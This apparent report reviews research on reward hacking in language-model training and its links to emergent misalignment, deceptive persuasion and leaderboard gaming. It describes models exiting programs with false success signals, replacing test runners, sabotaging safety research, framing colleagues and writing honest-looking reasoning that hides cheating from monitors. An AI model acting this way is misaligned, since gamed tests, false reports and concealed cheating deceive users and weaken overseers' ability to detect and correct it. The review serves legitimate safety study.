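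Trainers can also have a monitor look for cheating and penalise whatever it finds, but the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative called GRAFT. When the monitor detects cheating, training changes only a separate set of added weights, which the trainer removes at the end. In the paper's experiments, removing these weights also prevented some cheating that the monitor could not detect, while the model still learned the intended task. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

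### From cheating at code to wider misbehaviour

Training a model on a game with a loophole may strengthen a more general tendency to cheat, which would matter even if nobody will use the model to play that game. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

The best-known evidence that reward hacking can cause broader misalignment is a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe its design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The model first learned ways to cheat, either from invented documents or from its prompt, and then trained by RL on coding tasks where those tricks worked. One trick is to make the program exit with a success signal before any test has run. After learning to cheat, the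 Anthropic model also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its trainers' aims.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B. They took 103 coding problems, changed the tests so that a correct solution would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat in the prompt. After 24 updates, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They also became more misaligned on a combined measure, unlike models trained on a version without loopholes. In one of the measure's tests, an AI trading assistant learns that the company will give it a larger role if one more human colleague breaks the rules, and it has the chance to fabricate a violation.

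Other experiments showed a weaker effect. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained four open models. All four learned to cheat in at least some runs, but broader misbehaviour was inconsistent. After one run, a small model framed the colleague in 65% of trials but gave misaligned answers to general questions only 2.5% of the time. After another run of the same model, the figures were 39% and 3.5%.

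Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no broader misbehaviour in models that learned to cheat on coding tasks. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a varied set of these tasks without telling them how to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote a phrase such as "let's cheat" before cheating, and once replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Both models scored about the same as before training on tests of sabotage, blackmail and other misconduct.

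Both models did cheat more on tasks outside their coding training, including a test in which a model plays chess against the engine Stockfish and can tamper with the game. The cheating transferred inconsistently, though, and in unfamiliar settings the models often tried one trick and gave up.

*School of Reward Hacks*, published in 2025 by Taylor and colleagues, reported similar results using a different method. Yudelson and Ivanov write that its models learned to imitate an assistant that exploited the scoring in short, harmless conversations, many of which had nothing to do with computers. The models then cheated on new and more realistic tasks, and some, but not all, became misaligned in other ways.

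Cheating seems to spread to similar tasks, while wider misbehaviour seems to depend on the model and how it learned to cheat. In all three RL studies that found wider misbehaviour, the trainers had told the models about the tricks in advance, whereas in the study that found almost none, the models discovered the tricks themselves. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the invented documents may lead a model to see reward hacking as a single trait that goes with a malicious character. Their own training may also have been too short or too narrow to produce wider misbehaviour.

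A KL penalty, a common training setting that keeps a model close to its starting point, may also hide cheating. Golechha and colleagues found that models trained with the penalty still learned to cheat but wrote reasoning that appeared to solve the problem honestly. They compared no penalty with a weight of 0.02, which He and colleagues also used for their social games. A trainer who uses such a penalty can't rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal cheating.

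### Competing for customers and votes

A model can also learn to mislead when the scoring has no bug. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over an audience of 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini. The audience chose between two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post. The model then learned to imitate the version that most of them preferred and, in one method, also to predict their comments. El and Zou instructed the model to be truthful and used GPT-4o to check the results for false or misleading claims.

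These are the results for the method that also used the comments, with both models at eight billion weights:

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version (%) | Messages flagged, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5 | 0.91 → 1.27 |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0 | 5.70 → 7.23 |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5 | 1.66 → 4.79 |
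| Social media | Llama | 52.4 | 7.78 → 5.53 |

In one case, the trained model said a watch case was made of "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description never mentioned silicone. A simulated customer who can't check the material has no reason to penalise the claim.

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation on social media. That figure is for Qwen, whose posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 in 1,024. Its misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13, which is too small a change to mean much, especially as Qwen hardly got better at selling. Llama's disinformation on social media fell while its win rate rose, so competition doesn't always make a model less truthful.

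Their summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen. Llama's own disinformation rose by 26.2%, so the correct pairing supports their argument just as well.

Persuasive skill did transfer to people. When asked which product description would make them more likely to buy, people chose the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its win rate with the simulated customers. El and Zou tested the models on the same kinds of message the models were trained on, so the study doesn't show that dishonesty spreads to other work.

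### What this means for ordinary games

None of these studies trained a model on an ordinary board or video game, so the claim that game training would have the same effects is an inference. It is strongest for party games, because rewarding a model for the joke that players vote for is almost the same method El and Zou used.

For board games, it probably matters whether the model breaks the rules. Jose and Stastny think the misbehaviour spreads because models have learned from pretraining text to associate cheating with being a bad character. That applies to exploiting a bug to see the opponent's cards, but not to bluffing in poker, which the rules allow. If their explanation is right, training on a game with bugs is riskier than training on one that rewards ruthless play within the rules. The hidden-role games, in which deception is legal, had mixed effects on the model's honesty as an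 assistant.

### Permission to cheat

The same explanation suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which researchers tell the model in the training prompt that the exploit is allowed. The model still learns to use the exploit, but doing so is no longer disobedient, so training is less likely to strengthen a general tendency to misbehave.

In one such prompt, Jose and Stastny told the model that the only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as "aligned behavior in this case". Models trained with these prompts cheated but were about as well behaved in other tests as models that had never learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found the method effective, but Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues measured no benefit in the models they tested.

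The permission seems to work only if it is in the prompt during RL. Jose and Stastny also tried giving it before RL, by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find faults. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. After RL, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, worse than the 0.25 to 0.36 of models that had received no permission. Asking a model what it thinks of reward hacking is therefore a poor way to predict how far the hacking will lead to other misaligned behaviour.

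Even if permission stops the habit from spreading, the model has learned to cheat instead of learning the skill. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also warns that common remedies can hide misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. Fixing the scoring deals with both problems, so a trainer should do that first and use permission for the loopholes that remain. In games where deception is part of the rules, saying so in the training prompt takes almost no effort.

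### Leaderboards as targets

Developers can also optimise for a game's public ranking. According to AI Engineer's biography of Duffy, he believes that developers optimise for an evaluation once it becomes influential, and that a poorly designed one can then reward shallow substitutes for ability. Duffy's company sells both evaluations and training on games, so it has an interest in which tests become influential, but his concern also applies to its own games.

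The SocialGym results show how this can happen without any cheating. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which chess players also use. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected share of wins against B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The smallest model that He and colleagues trained, with 1.7 billion weights, improved its rating over 17 games from 922 to 1056, close to GPT-4o's 1066. By the rating formula, its expected share of wins against GPT-4o rose from 30% to 49%, so the two look equally good at social games.

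The small model's rating is high largely because it was trained on some of the games that the leaderboard counts. Against Gemma-3-27B, it won 80.8% of matches on the three games used in training, while GPT-4o won 58.1%. On the three held-out games, the small model won 36.7% and GPT-4o won 57.8%.

Exploits can distort a ranking further. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same tasks and finds much more reward hacking in R1-Zero, the one trained with RL. A model trained with RL may therefore rise on a leaderboard by exploiting a loophole in the scoring rather than by playing well.

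Leaderboard operators can slow this down by keeping some games secret and replacing them once developers have had a chance to train on them. They can also ask developers which games each model was trained on and rate it separately on the rest. The small SocialGym model would then rank well below GPT-4o on the games it had not been trained on.
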